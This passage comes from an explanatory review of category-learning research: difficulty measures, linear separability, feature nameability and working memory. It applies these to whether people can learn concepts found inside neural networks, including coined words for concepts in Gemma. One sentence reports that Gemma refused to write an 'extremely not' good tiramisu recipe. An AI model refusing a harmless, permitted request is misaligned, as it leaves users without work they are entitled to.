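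Three of the competing measures came from an earlier study of human learning and nine from machine learning. The next table gives results for seven of them. The first column of figures gives each measure's average rank correlation across the four data sets, and the second shows how well each measure accounted for error rates when the researchers pooled all 17 structures.

| Measure | Average rank correlation | Variance explained, pooled |
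|---|---|---|
| Striatal Difficulty Measure | 0.87 | 87% |
| Errors from giving each item its nearest neighbour's category | 0.58 | 83% |
| Number of spheres needed to cover the categories | 0.57 | 83% |
| Distance to the nearest item in the same category, relative to the other | 0.60 | 76% |
| Share of item pairs that are close together and in the same category | 0.80 | 76% |
| Errors made by a perfect classifier | 0.39 | 73% |
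| Share of items linked to a neighbour in the other category | 0.81 | 9% |
| Overlap of the categories on each dimension | 0.67 | 2% |

The Striatal Difficulty Measure did best in both columns, but by small margins. The researchers left out learning models with several adjustable parameters, such as ALCOVE, so the comparison doesn't show whether the measure would beat them.

The 87% should also be interpreted with caution. The studies used different amounts of training, and the error rates for the six types are averages over all of training, while those for the other 11 structures come from the end. Error rates averaged 6.4% for the six types and 24.2% for the other 11. Knowing only which group a structure belonged to would explain about 42% of the variance.

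Rosedahl and Ashby averaged the measure over ten values of γ from 5 to 50, rather than choosing a value to fit the results. The order of the structures within each data set was the same throughout that range. Choosing the best single value, 10, would have raised the explained variance to 91%.

### The six types worked out

The measure is easy to calculate by hand for the six types. If *d*² is the number of features on which two items differ, and γ is set so that one difference gives a similarity of 0.5, then two differences give 0.25 and three give 0.125.

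In type I, 8 of the 12 pairs within the categories differ in one feature and 4 differ in two, so *S*_W is 8 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.25 = 5. Of the 16 pairs between the categories, 4 differ in one feature, 8 in two and 4 in three, so *S*_B is 4 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.125 = 4.5. The ratio is 4.5/5, or 0.90.

| Type | Within, *S*_W | Between, *S*_B | Ratio | Mentions in shortest formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
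| I | 5.00 | 4.50 | 0.90 | 1 |
| IV | 4.50 | 5.00 | 1.11 | 5 |
| III | 4.25 | 5.25 | 1.24 | 4 |
| V | 3.75 | 5.75 | 1.53 | 6 |
| II | 3.50 | 6.00 | 1.71 | 4 |
| VI | 3.00 | 6.50 | 2.17 | 10 |

The two sums add up to 9.5 for every type, because each type divides the same 28 pairs. Choosing a different similarity for items that differ in one feature would change the ratios but not their order.

Type II is second in the classic order but fifth here, because the formula doesn't account for a learner's ability to ignore size. Type V comes after type IV because one member of each category is isolated from the other three, as Nosofsky and Palmeri point out.

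This is exactly the order they found with colours. For the shapes in the Indiana experiment, however, the ratios explain only about 58% of the variance in error rates, compared with about 95% for the length of the shortest formula. Both measures put type I first and type VI last, but they place type II differently, and its difficulty also varies most between experiments.

Attention can account for much of the disagreement. If a learner ignores size and divides the freed attention between shape and colour, each difference in shape or colour adds 1.5 to *d*² instead of 1, and the ratio for type II falls from 1.71 to 1.13. This is lower than the unadjusted ratio for type III and about the same as that for type IV.

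### Choosing between the two measures

Rosedahl and Ashby explain the failure on type II by arguing that types I and II are rule-based tasks, to which the measure shouldn't apply, while types III to VI are more like information-integration tasks. They also consider that people may learn none of the six procedurally. The explanation is plausible for type II, but type IV also has a rule people can state ("at least two of large, black and square"). If researchers classify a task only after seeing the results, no result can count against either measure.

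Rosedahl and Ashby used the Striatal Difficulty Measure to match categories for new experiments in *Linear Separability, Irrelevant Variability, and Categorization Difficulty* (2022), where they also maintain that no single measure covers both kinds of task. For instance, the Striatal Difficulty Measure doesn't predict that people learn the vertical disc categories faster than the diagonal ones, because the distances between the discs are the same in both.

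Pape and colleagues came closer to a common measure with information complexity. It adds up how uncertain an item's category remains when a learner knows none, one, two or all of its features. Uncertainty is 1 if both categories are equally likely and 0 if the category is certain. In type II, it is 1 when the learner knows no features or only one. Knowing shape and colour reduces it to 0, but the other two pairs leave it at 1.

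Type II scores 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 if the calculation uses the most informative features at each step, and 1 + 1 + ⅔, or 2.67, if it averages over all the possible choices. Using the most informative features puts the six types in the classic order, including the tie between types III, IV and V, while averaging gives the same order as the similarity ratios. But a researcher still has to know which version suits the learners. The same is true of an exemplar model with attention weights, which can produce either order. It seems impossible to predict difficulty from the categories alone, without information about how people perceive and attend to the items.

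The choice of measure for a machine concept should therefore depend on the checks a researcher has already made. If a short rule reproduces nearly all of the network's answers and people can attend to its features separately, Boolean complexity is the better guide. If the best rule that can be stated gets many items wrong, or the features merge as hue and brightness do, the researcher should use the Striatal Difficulty Measure. In doubtful cases, it makes sense to calculate both and predict which of two concepts is harder only when the measures agree. The two scales have no common unit, so the difficulty of a formula with four mentions can't be compared directly with that of a similarity ratio of 1.2.

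### What the measure needs, and where it is untested

The formula requires distances as people perceive them, and even for two-valued features it isn't obvious how far apart the values should be. For the six types, Rosedahl and Ashby put the two values of each feature at 0 and 100. With γ at 50 or less, the calculated similarity between any two different items is then practically zero.

Similarity ratings can supply the distances for a small set of items. Nosofsky and Palmeri turned the ratings of their eight colours into a three-dimensional map that accounted for 99.99% of the variance in the average ratings. For photographs of everyday objects, researchers can use public collections of human judgements, but *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) warns that none of the three it used measures visual similarity alone. People who judge a photograph of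 a wolf similar to one of a dog may be thinking partly of what the animals are.

Without such distances, a researcher may still be able to estimate the difficulty of individual images. *L-WISE* (2024) reports that neural networks whose responses resemble people's could predict what proportion of people would classify an image correctly. Choosing training images by predicted difficulty, and altering them to make them easier to recognise, raised learners' accuracy on new, unaltered images by 33–72% relative to a control group. This could help someone choose examples for teaching a concept, but it doesn't show whether one concept is harder to learn than another.

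A suitable γ is known only for striped discs. Rosedahl and Ashby (2022) found six earlier experiments with these discs that met their requirements, including at least 500 trials per person. A γ of 20 accounted for 93% of the variance in final accuracy across the six experiments, and any value between about 14 and 37 accounted for at least 90%. With other materials, a researcher can try a wide range of values and trust only the comparisons whose results are the same at every value.

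All 17 structures in the original test had two or three dimensions, but photographs may need many more. When items vary in many unrelated ways, most pairs tend to be about equally far apart, so the ratio may barely distinguish easy concepts from hard ones. Independent tests would also be valuable, because Ashby helped develop the theory behind the measure and was an author of three of the four studies used to test it.

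Machine concepts that apply to few items raise a further problem. With 10 members and 90 non-members, there are 900 pairs between the categories and 4,050 within them, so the ratio would be only 0.22 even if all the items looked identical. Comparisons between concepts should therefore use equal numbers of members and non-members, and the same number of items for each concept.

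## Whether a straight boundary makes a category easier

Neither the length of a rule nor the Striatal Difficulty Measure takes account of the shape of the boundary between two categories. Many psychologists expected the shape to matter, because prototype theory implies that people learn categories more easily if a straight boundary separates them. The question also matters for machine concepts, because researchers often find a concept inside a network by looking for a straight boundary.

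### What a weighted sum can do

Two categories are linearly separable if a weighted sum of the features and one cut-off can divide them without error. In Type IV, for example, an item gets one point each for being large, black and square, and it belongs to A if it has at least two points. On a graph, the boundary is a straight line for two features and a flat plane for three.

No weighted sum can separate the categories in an exclusive-or rule such as type II, where black squares and white triangles belong to A. Suppose that being square is worth *p* points and being black *q* points. A black square scores *p* + *q* and a white triangle 0, for a total of *p* + *q*. White squares score *p* and black triangles *q*, which gives B the same total. If both kinds of A item scored above the cut-off and both kinds of B item below it, A's total would have to be higher. Points for size don't help, because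 each kind of item comes in both sizes. Similar arguments rule out types III, V and VI, so only types I and IV are linearly separable.

### Why prototype and exemplar models disagree

In prototype models, an item *x* belongs to A when it is closer to A's average, *a*, than to B's average, *b*:

Σₘ (*x*ₘ − *a*ₘ)² < Σₘ (*x*ₘ − *b*ₘ)²

When the brackets are multiplied out, the squares of *x*ₘ cancel, which leaves

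Σₘ 2(*a*ₘ − *b*ₘ)*x*ₘ > Σₘ (*a*ₘ² − *b*ₘ²).

Comparing an item with each category's average, or prototype, amounts to using a weighted sum with a cut-off. A person who used only prototypes could therefore never fully learn a category that isn't linearly separable. In type II, the two averages are identical, so the comparison would be useless.

In exemplar models, an item's close neighbours contribute disproportionately to its total similarity to a category. Suppose again that each difference halves the similarity of two items. Two neighbours that each differ from an item in two features have a combined similarity of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If one neighbour differs in one feature and the other in three, the total is 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, although the average number of differences is the same. Exemplar models therefore predict that people will do well when categories contain close pairs, whether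 or not a straight line divides the categories.

### Experiments with three items per category

Medin and Schwanenflugel (1981), in *Linear separability in classification learning*, set the two predictions against each other in four experiments. The last used categories with the following structure, shown here with shapes:

| Structure | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Separable | small black square, large white square, large black triangle | small white square, small black triangle, large white triangle |
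| Not separable | small black square, small white square, large black triangle | large white square, large white triangle, small black triangle |

In the separable structure, each member of A has two of the three properties large, black and square, and each member of B has one. Average similarity is the same in both structures. Two members of the same category share one feature on average, and two items from different categories share 1.33. But the non-separable categories contain two pairs that differ in only one feature, and the separable ones contain none.

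Medin and Schwanenflugel found no evidence that linear separability was a major constraint on learning. Exemplar theorists often cited the result, but the evidence was weaker than its influence suggests. Levering, Conaway and Kurtz (2020), in *Revisiting the linear separability constraint*, point out that Medin and Schwanenflugel's last experiment had only 16 people per group and that only 11 of the 32 reached the learning criterion. The items were photographs of faces that differed in hair colour, hair length and smile, and no photograph appeared twice. People learning the non-separable categories averaged 65% correct, about the score they would have got by using a single feature. The two groups might have performed similarly because most people in both had learned very little.

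Levering and colleagues repeated the comparison with 270 students, using geometric shapes and 25 blocks of six trials. Students learning the non-separable categories got 80.6% of their answers right during training, compared with 74.5% for students learning the separable ones. In a final test without feedback, the figures were 92% and 84%. If the true difference was this large, the 1981 experiment had about a one-in-four chance of detecting it.

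Each non-separable category has one member that resembles the other category more than its own. In the table, these are the large and small black triangles. Students made more errors on them during training, but by the final test only 18 of 126 misclassified either one, and only three misclassified both, as a pure prototype learner would. ALCOVE, the exemplar model, reproduced the advantage of the non-separable categories. A prototype version of the model could not, with any settings the researchers tried.

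This is strong evidence that people don't need a straight boundary, but weaker evidence about how much one can help, because students in the separable condition don't seem to have used it. The test included the large black square, which nobody had seen in training. Anyone who had learned the two-out-of-three rule would put it in A, because it has all three properties, and would put the small white triangle in B. Students gave these answers 54% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. Those who had made no mistakes on the six training items did no better.

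### Larger categories

People can memorise the items when each category has only three members. Smith, Murray and Minda (1997), in *Straight talk about linear separability*, therefore repeated earlier studies using larger, more clearly distinct categories. They concluded that prototypes and linear separability may have more influence under these conditions.

Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, tracked how people learned categories of this kind. Their items were six-letter nonsense words, seven per category, built around pairs of prototypes such as "gafuzi" and "wysero". In the non-separable version, each category had one exception that shared five letters with the other category's prototype. The two versions matched in average similarity, both within and between categories. By the end of 392 trials, 32 students averaged 84% on the separable categories and 81% on the non-separable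 ones. In a second experiment, another 32 students had 560 trials and reached 89% and 86%. The researchers reported no reliable effect of separability on accuracy in either experiment.

They also fitted a prototype model and an exemplar model to each student's answers at successive stages. They measured fit by the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed accuracy, so lower values are better. Early in the longer experiment, the prototype model fitted the answers to non-separable categories better, at 0.47 against 0.56. By the end, the exemplar model fitted much better, at 0.30 against 0.65. This suggests that people start by judging how typical an item looks and later remember individual items, including the exceptions. If so, a non-separable machine concept may seem unlearnable in the first hundred trials but become learnable with practice, as long as the exceptions are few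 and appear often.

In 2001, Mark Blair and Donald Homa found a clearer learning advantage for linearly separable categories. They taught people four categories at once, with three or nine patterns in each. More people behaved as if they needed a straight boundary when the categories were large. An exemplar model could not explain many of the results. Rosedahl and Ashby object that linear separability is harder to define for four categories than for two. They also suggest that people may learn distorted copies of a prototype through a different memory system, so Rosedahl and Ashby would not extend their own conclusions to tasks that use such copies.

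### Exclusive-or in monkeys and people

Exclusive-or is a harder test than a category with a few exceptions, because it has no typical member. In *The Learning of Exclusive-Or Categories by Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) and Humans*, Smith, Coutinho and Couchman (2011) tested both species on versions with three different numbers of dimensions, and both kept making many errors in all of them. Smith, Zakrzewski and colleagues (2016) report in their review, *Categorization: The View from Animal Cognition*, that the macaques were only 75% correct after thousands of trials. With four items, 75% is also the best score a straight boundary can give.

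The Indiana students, by contrast, learned type II faster than any type except type I. Smith, Coutinho and Couchman suggest that people sometimes overcome their preference for straight boundaries by using language. "Black squares and white triangles" is easy to say, and people who describe the category this way need neither a prototype nor a memory of each item. This would also help explain why type II becomes harder when the features are difficult to name or to attend to separately. But this is an interpretation of the difference between species, which differ in much besides language.

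### Curved boundaries and irrelevant variation

All these experiments used items that people could memorise. Rosedahl and Ashby tested whether separability matters when there are too many items to memorise and no rule that people can easily state. They taught 120 students, 40 for each of three category structures, to sort striped discs over 600 trials. The first structure had a diagonal line separating two narrow bands of discs. The second had a curved boundary but an equally wide gap between the categories. They adjusted the curved categories until the Striatal Difficulty Measure was nearly the same as for the first structure. The third structure had a straight diagonal boundary like the first, but its bands were 80 units long instead of 50.

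The extra length is irrelevant variation, because moving along the boundary never changes a disc's category. But it spreads the discs out, so a new disc is less likely to look like one the learner has already seen. The table gives accuracy on the last 100 trials for the 75 students whose answers best fitted a strategy that combined the two dimensions.

| Boundary | Striatal Difficulty Measure | Accuracy |
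|---|---|---|
| Straight, short bands | 0.571 | 85% |
| Curved | 0.574 | 82% |
| Straight, long bands | 0.585 | 77% |

The difference between the straight and curved boundaries was not reliable, and it nearly disappeared when the researchers included all the students. Lengthening the bands clearly raised errors, from 23% to 32% among all the students.

Rosedahl and Ashby conclude that separability by itself makes no difference in such tasks. The result with all 120 students supports this moderately well, since the data were about six times as likely if the two structures were equally hard as if they differed in difficulty. Among the 75 students in the table, the data were only about twice as likely. Rosedahl and Ashby also report that the Striatal Difficulty Measure explained 99% of the variance in errors across the three structures. This is not a demanding test, because the measure only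 had to give two structures similar values and the third a higher one.

A second experiment tested the effect of irrelevant variation in a rule-based task. Eighty students sorted discs by a single dimension, with long or short bands and with or without a gap between the categories. Average accuracy was 94% with a gap and 82% without one. Band length had no detectable effect on accuracy in either case.

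Rosedahl and Ashby count this contrast as further evidence for two learning systems, but an exemplar model with adjustable attention can also explain it. In the rule-based task, learners can ignore the dimension along which the bands were stretched. In the diagonal task, the bands stretch along both dimensions, and learners need both.

Photographs vary in many ways that have nothing to do with any particular concept. On either account, people who can't state a machine concept's rule will probably learn it faster from examples with less of this variation. But they may then do worse on the varied images the network processes. Rosedahl and Ashby cite studies in which irrelevant variation helped people learn to read, learn a second language and throw a ball.

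### Does the choice of measure settle the dispute?

Rosedahl and Ashby propose that the results conflict because the studies used different kinds of tasks. When features have only two values, people can always put the categories into words, so the length of the shortest formula should determine difficulty. When features are continuous and people can't state a rule, similarity should determine difficulty. They give separability no role in either case.

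The six types fit this proposal. Of the three middle types, only type IV is separable, yet students in the Indiana experiment found it no easier than types III and V. (Rosedahl and Ashby once call type IV the non-separable one by mistake.)

Rosedahl and Ashby explain the results of Levering and colleagues by the length of the formulas. The formula for the non-separable categories needs five mentions, and the one for the separable categories needs eight. These counts assume that the formula must exclude the two shapes students never saw in training. If it may put those shapes in either category, the counts fall to four and five, so the formula for the non-separable categories is still shorter, but by only one mention.

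Similarity explains this result equally well. If each difference halves similarity, the Striatal Difficulty Measure is 1.79 for the non-separable structure and 2.25 for the separable one. The experiment therefore can't show that formula length is the right measure for two-valued features.

An older finding is a bigger problem for the proposal. In 1986, William Wattenmaker and his colleagues described imaginary people by four behaviours each and asked participants to sort them into two categories. Participants learned non-separable categories more easily when the behaviours concerned four different traits, but separable ones more easily when all four concerned the same trait, such as honesty. Adding up signs of one trait comes more naturally than adding up signs of unrelated traits. The formula for a category is the same length in both cases, so its length can't explain the reversal.

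*Exemplar models can't see the forest for the trees* (Conaway and Kurtz, 2015) also provides contrary evidence, using continuous features. It compared three category structures, each with eight items that varied on two dimensions. All three required attention to both dimensions and had the same distances within and between categories. People learned the structure with a straight diagonal boundary better than the two without a straight boundary, and classified new items better. ALCOVE could not reproduce this because it predicted that all three would be equally difficult.

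It is unclear why this experiment and Rosedahl and Ashby's disagree. One used eight repeated items and the other used hundreds of different ones, but earlier work on category size suggests that the larger set should favour a straight boundary. *Multitask learning over shared subspaces* also reports better performance on linear tasks (73.5%) than on non-linear ones (58.9%), but participants always did the linear tasks second, so practice may explain the gap.

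The proposal is a reasonable default because separability has no consistent effect across these experiments. When researchers controlled similarity, separability sometimes helped, sometimes made no difference and once was associated with worse performance. It may still help when a concept has many members clustered around a typical example, or when its features all seem to indicate the same thing.

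### What a linear probe can show

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. It learns a direction and a cut-off, and assigns an input to the concept if the input's activations lie past the cut-off along that direction. If the probe does well on new inputs, the concept is approximately linearly separable in the activations.

Probes need to be tested on new inputs. A probe on a layer with 4,096 units can usually separate 1,000 images into any two groups, even random ones, because it has more weights to adjust than images to classify. But even success on new inputs is little evidence of whether people would learn the concept easily.

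A concept that a probe can separate with a straight boundary may still be hard for people to learn, because the probe and the person start from different features. For example, if a network represents along one direction whether two squares on a card match, a probe will find a straight boundary whether or not people notice the match. Even if a concept is linearly separable in the features people see, the experiments give little reason to expect that this alone will make it easy to learn.

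*Linear and Non-Linear Visual Feature Learning in Rat and Humans* (Bossens and Op de Beeck, 2016) describes a task that people learned but a linear classifier did not. The study used four figures, each with a vertical bar and two side arms that could be high or low. In one task, the answer depended on the position of a single arm. In the other, it depended on whether the two arms were at the same height, which is an exclusive-or of their positions. A linear classifier trained on the output of a computer model of early vision quickly learned the first task and failed the second. Rats also learned only the first task. But the 34 students who took part learned the second task faster than the first, presumably because they saw at once that some figures were symmetrical.

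The computer model represented only the early stages of vision. A deeper network might represent symmetry along a separate direction. A linear probe would then succeed at both tasks, and its success wouldn't show which task people would find easier.

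## Checking whether the features have names

Even a rule about a single feature can be awkward to state if the feature has no common name. "Red things belong to A" is easy to say, but to state the rule "Things of that pinkish-grey colour belong to A", the learner first has to find a way to describe the colour. Psychologists call a feature nameable if people can readily name it.

### Measuring nameability

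Researchers usually show a feature to many people, ask what they would call it, and see how much the answers agree. The simplest measure is modal agreement, the share of answers that use the most common name. If six out of ten people call a colour "red" and four call it "pink", modal agreement is 60%. It is still 60% if the other four each give a different name, such as "pink", "ruby", "carmine" and "crimson", although the group as a whole agrees less.

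To capture this difference, Zettersten and Lupyan (2020), in *Finding categories through words*, used a measure from ecology called Simpson's diversity index:

*D* = Σᵢ *n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

Here *N* is the number of answers and *n*ᵢ is the number of people who gave name *i*. *D* is the chance that two answers picked at random are the same, so a high value means people agree. If six of ten people say "red" and four say "pink", *D* is 0.47. If the other four all give different names instead, *D* is 0.33.

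How much a group agrees on a name is an imperfect guide to how easily each person finds one. For example, some people always say "handbag" and others always say "purse", without hesitating. But earlier research suggests that when people disagree about what to call something, they usually also find it hard to name.

The length of people's descriptions is another possible measure. People often needed several words, such as "light dusty rose", for the less nameable colours. But Zettersten and Lupyan relied on agreement, so their results don't show how well length would predict learning.

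### Seven experiments on the same kind of rule

Zettersten and Lupyan chose their colours from an online survey with almost three million answers. In their first experiment, at least 80% of answers gave the same name for each easy-to-name colour, and fewer than 10% did for each hard-to-name colour.

Fifty people sorted discs made of three coloured segments. The colour of one segment always determined the category, and the other two segments predicted it less reliably. The determining segment was blue or orange for half of the people and mustard or a pinkish grey for the other half. Everyone had 24 trials with feedback.

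The later experiments used different materials, but the rule still depended on a single feature. Within each experiment, the easy and hard versions had the same structure.

| Experiment and features | People | Accuracy, easy to name | Accuracy, hard to name | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Colours | 50 | 84% | 68% | 1.01 |
| 2. Colours, new decisive pair | 50 | 83% | 75% | 0.62 |
| 3. Colours, everyone learns both versions | 39 | 76% | 62% | 0.95 |
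| 4. New colours, everyone learns both versions | 39 | 78% | 66% | 0.93 |
| 5. Irregular shapes | 48 | 86% | 68% | 1.12 |
| 6. Irregular shapes, matched for how easily people tell them apart | 120 | 82% | 66% | 0.93 |
| 7. The same shapes, upright or rotated | 119 | 72% | 64% | 0.46 |

The effect size is the difference in average accuracy divided by a standard deviation. In experiments 3 and 4, the standard deviation is that of each person's difference between the two versions, so those two effect sizes aren't directly comparable with the rest.

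The averages don't show the large difference in how many people failed. In the first two experiments together, 16 of the 50 people with hard colours got fewer than six of the last eight trials right, compared with two of the 50 with easy colours.

Blue and orange differ more than mustard and pinkish grey, so people in the first experiment might have found them easier to tell apart. The second experiment therefore used red and brown, which are closer than the hard-to-name pair on a standard scale of colour difference (24 units against 32). The advantage of the easy-to-name colours was about half as large but still reliable.

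For the fourth experiment, Zettersten and Lupyan chose new colours and timed other students as they judged whether two colours were the same. The average times for the easy-to-name and hard-to-name colours were within a millisecond of each other. Across the third and fourth experiments, people learned better when the colours were easier to tell apart, but nameability still predicted accuracy after the researchers controlled for this and for the colours' saturation.

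The irregular shapes were random polygons, some of which happen to look like a bear or a swan. The last experiment used tangrams, figures built from triangles and similar pieces. 36% of people called one of them a duck when it was upright, but no name got more than 9% when it was rotated. Rotation doesn't change how complex a figure's outline is, so this was the best-controlled of the seven experiments. It also found the smallest effect. The difference was no longer reliable among the 73 people who had learned the categories by the end, but nameability may also affect whether people learn the categories at all, and leaving out those who didn't removes that part of the effect.

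### Children, and learning from rewards

Zettersten, Bredemann and colleagues (2023), in *Nameability supports rule-based category learning in children and adults*, turned the task into a game about feeding aliens, using the colours from the second experiment. 97 children aged four to six and 90 adults each completed 48 trials. Adults got 96% right with colours that were easy to name and 87% with colours that were hard to name, an effect size of 1.06.

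The children's overall scores, 71% and 66%, did not differ reliably. A gap of about ten percentage points appeared only towards the end of each round, with an effect size of 0.57 in the final training block. Nearly all the children knew the names of the easy colours, yet they learned much less well than adults. So having names for the features isn't enough to make a simple rule easy to learn. The researchers suggest that children may not look for a simple rule at first, in which case names would help only once they do.

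Radulescu, Vong and Gureckis (2022), in *Name that state*, found a similar advantage when people learned from rewards. In their first experiment, 98 people repeatedly chose one of three creatures that differed in colour and shape. Choosing the creature with the "magic feature", a particular colour or shape, earned a reward 75% of the time, and choosing another earned one 25% of the time. People chose better when the features were easy to name, but the effect size was only about 0.23, judging by the reported test statistic. Each magic feature lasted for just 18 trials and the rewards were unreliable, which may have limited how much names could help.

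In a second experiment, people learned which of three keys went with each tangram. They did better with upright figures than with rotated ones, especially when they had more figures to learn at once.

Radulescu and colleagues also estimated nameability with CLIP, a neural network trained to match images with captions. They gave CLIP the names people had used most often and measured how uncertain it was about which name fitted each feature. A simulated learner that learned more slowly about features with uncertain names showed the same advantage as people did. CLIP could provide an easy first check on a long list of features, although it still needs candidate names.

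### Names or familiarity

Zettersten and Lupyan's explanation is that names give learners compact hypotheses to test. A learner who thinks "it's the red ones" can easily remember the idea and check it on the next disc, while one who thinks "it's that pinkish-purplish colour" may describe the same colour differently next time and lose track of what they were testing. People's own accounts fit this explanation, since those who had learned with nameable shapes were more likely to describe the categories by individual features, such as "the one with the bear goes to the left".

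Alternatively, people may simply be more familiar with nameable features, and find familiar things easier to notice and remember. Several results bear on the choice between the two:

- Dull colours dominate both natural and urban scenes, but they tend to be harder to name. If seeing a colour often were enough, people should do better with the dull ones.
- People were unlikely to have seen any of the polygons or tangrams before. But a polygon that people call a bear presumably looks like one, and rotating a tangram removes the resemblance along with the name. The shapes therefore don't rule out an advantage for things that remind people of something they know.
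- Children who knew more of the unusual colour words, such as "mauve", did better with the hard colours but not with the easy ones. This favours names, although the result only just remained reliable after the researchers allowed for age and general vocabulary, and adults showed no such pattern.
- When people did a mild verbal task while learning, nameability helped them as much as before. Either the task was too easy to stop them from naming the colours silently, or years of naming had already changed how they perceived them.

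A better test would teach some people names for unfamiliar features and let others see the same features equally often without names. Researchers could also compare speakers of different languages, as Zettersten and Lupyan propose. If names cause the advantage, a category's difficulty should depend on the learner's language. Zettersten and Lupyan looked at data on 20 languages and found that the colours easiest to name in English are often not the easiest to name in other languages. The correlation with English ranged from 0.56 for Cantonese to −0.19 for Umpila, an Australian language.

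Nameability is useful for predicting difficulty whichever explanation is correct. The cause matters more to someone who hopes to make a feature easier to learn about by giving it a name.

### What formula length leaves out

Boolean complexity treats all features alike, so "blue" and "mustard" both have a complexity of 1. It therefore predicts no difference between the easy and hard versions of Zettersten and Lupyan's categories, although accuracy differed by 8 to 18 percentage points. The Striatal Difficulty Measure doesn't predict the difference either. It would predict that the hard colours in the fourth experiment were no harder to learn, because they were about as far apart as the easy ones or further.

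Vocabulary can also affect which features go into the formula. In Zettersten and Lupyan's example, someone who knows the English alphabet can sort figures made of a horizontal and a vertical line by whether they look more like a T or an L, instead of combining the positions of the two lines.

One could adjust the formula by counting a hard-to-name feature as more than one mention. But these experiments don't show how much more, because none of them compared the effect of a hard-to-name feature with the effect of a longer rule. For now, it is safer to compare the formulas of two machine concepts only if their features are about equally easy to name.

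A researcher can check whether the features have names by showing each one to a few dozen people who speak the learners' language and asking what they would call it. For the tangrams, 22 people named each version. The naming scores (*D*) are best compared within one kind of feature, because *D* was about 0.7 for the easy-to-name colours but only 0.14 for the easy-to-name shapes in the sixth experiment, even though nameability made a similar difference to learning in both cases.

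### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues doubt that the sentiment neuron represents the ordinary idea of sentiment, and they propose that researchers coin new words for machine concepts. A word is shorter than a paragraph of explanation, and it can be combined with other words. An unfamiliar word also reminds people that the concept may differ from the human one it resembles. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that people can use a word to refer to a concept without understanding it, and that the learner must still be capable of understanding the concept.

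They demonstrated the idea with Gemma, a language model from Google. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. They added a new word and adjusted only its embedding until Gemma gave the kind of response they wanted to requests containing the word.

Two of the new words conveyed human concepts to Gemma. One made it better at keeping to a requested length, and the other made its answers more varied. A third word was meant to convey to people Gemma's idea of a good answer. Gemma rated its own answers, and the researchers trained the word on the contrast between high-rated and low-rated ones. When they asked for "extremely" good answers in this sense, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. Gemma refused to give an "extremely not" good tiramisu recipe, which fits the low ratings it often gave to refusals.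 A reader could learn something about Gemma's standards from such examples, but the experiment measured only Gemma's ratings.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as short, flattering or wrong answers. On average, the words produced 92% of the change in behaviour found in the training examples. The researchers then asked Gemma what the words meant and replaced the words with its explanations. Long explanations, summarised by another model, produced 83% of the change, and the best one-word synonyms produced 39%.

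Some of the synonyms worked on models but would make little sense to people. Gemma generated "lack" as a synonym for a word that stood for one-sentence answers. Requesting "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and also shortened responses from Gemini, another Google model. A description can therefore pass a test on language models and still be useless to a human learner, so researchers need to test names and descriptions on people.

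### Whether a label helps people learn

The experiments on nameability don't show whether a coined word would help people learn a machine concept, because the names in those experiments were for features, and a coined word would name the category.

In *Language is not Just for Talking*, Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland (2007) taught adults to sort aliens into categories and gave some of the adults a name for each category. The names added no information about which alien belonged where, but the adults who received them learned faster. However, Kaicher, Markman and Gwilliams (2026), in *Are Redundant Labels Helpful during Category Learning?*, repeated one of the experiments online and did not find that names made learning faster. It is therefore uncertain whether naming a machine concept would help people learn it faster.

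A name's effect on learning may depend on the category. *Linguistic Overhypotheses in Category Learning* (2020) describes a computational model in which a name leads learners to expect a certain kind of structure. In the model, the name speeds up learning if the category has that structure and slows it down otherwise. A network's concept could easily have a different structure.

Names may also have benefits other than speed. In *Mind Melds*, an experiment with two categories, people's representations of the categories became more alike if they had heard names for them. A shared word might help a research team agree on what a machine concept includes. Once people have learned the concept and its name, they could also use it as a nameable feature in rules for other concepts. The evidence on nameability would give the most reason to expect a benefit from this last use.

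## Counting what a learner must hold in mind

A rule can be short and use only features with familiar names, yet still require a person to consider too many things at once. Working memory holds very little. Psychologists have estimated its capacity in several ways, and they got different answers partly because they counted different things.

### Items, chunks and relations

George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind at a time. The best-known evidence comes from tests in which people hear a list of digits, letters or words once and repeat it in order. An item can also be a familiar group of these, called a chunk. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. This turns nine items into three, but only for someone who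 knows the abbreviations.

In 2001, Nelson Cowan put the limit at about four chunks. He relied on tests in which people had little chance to repeat the items to themselves or to group them, so repetition and grouping probably account for some of Miller's higher figure. People can also track about four moving objects. When they have to remember which feature belongs to which object, the limit in some experiments is only one or two.

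These are estimates of how much people can store. A person who applies a rule also has to relate the features to one another. In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested how many variables people can relate at once. They showed people bar graphs of invented data about everyday topics, such as cakes. In a two-way interaction, the effect of one variable depends on another. For example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference might be stronger for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes. In a three-way interaction, that difference depends on a third variable, such as whether the cakes have icing.

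The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience with this kind of data. They had to choose the wording that made a description match the graph. Each variable had two values, so every extra variable doubled the number of bars. To separate the effect of complexity from that of graph size, the researchers compared one three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions, which also took eight bars. They compared a four-way interaction with a pair of three-way interactions in the same way.

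Halford and colleagues found that people reading graphs were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and did no better than guessing with five. The University of Queensland (2005) reports that their confidence fell too. The researchers concluded that four variables are at the limit of what people can process. Since the participants were used to reading such graphs, other people might reach their limit with fewer variables.

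People can regroup variables into chunks, and the descriptions encouraged this by treating "prefer fresh cakes to frozen" as a single thing that the other variables could strengthen or weaken. The researchers chose problems that are hard to break down further, so their limit applies only when a person finds no better way to regroup the variables.

Some categories that look impossible by this standard can be applied with an easy procedure. In a larger version of type VI, for example, an item belongs to A if an odd number of five lights are on. All five variables interact, but anyone who can count can apply the rule by checking the lights one at a time and remembering only the count so far. Discovering the rule from examples would be much harder.

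### Do people with better working memory learn categories faster?

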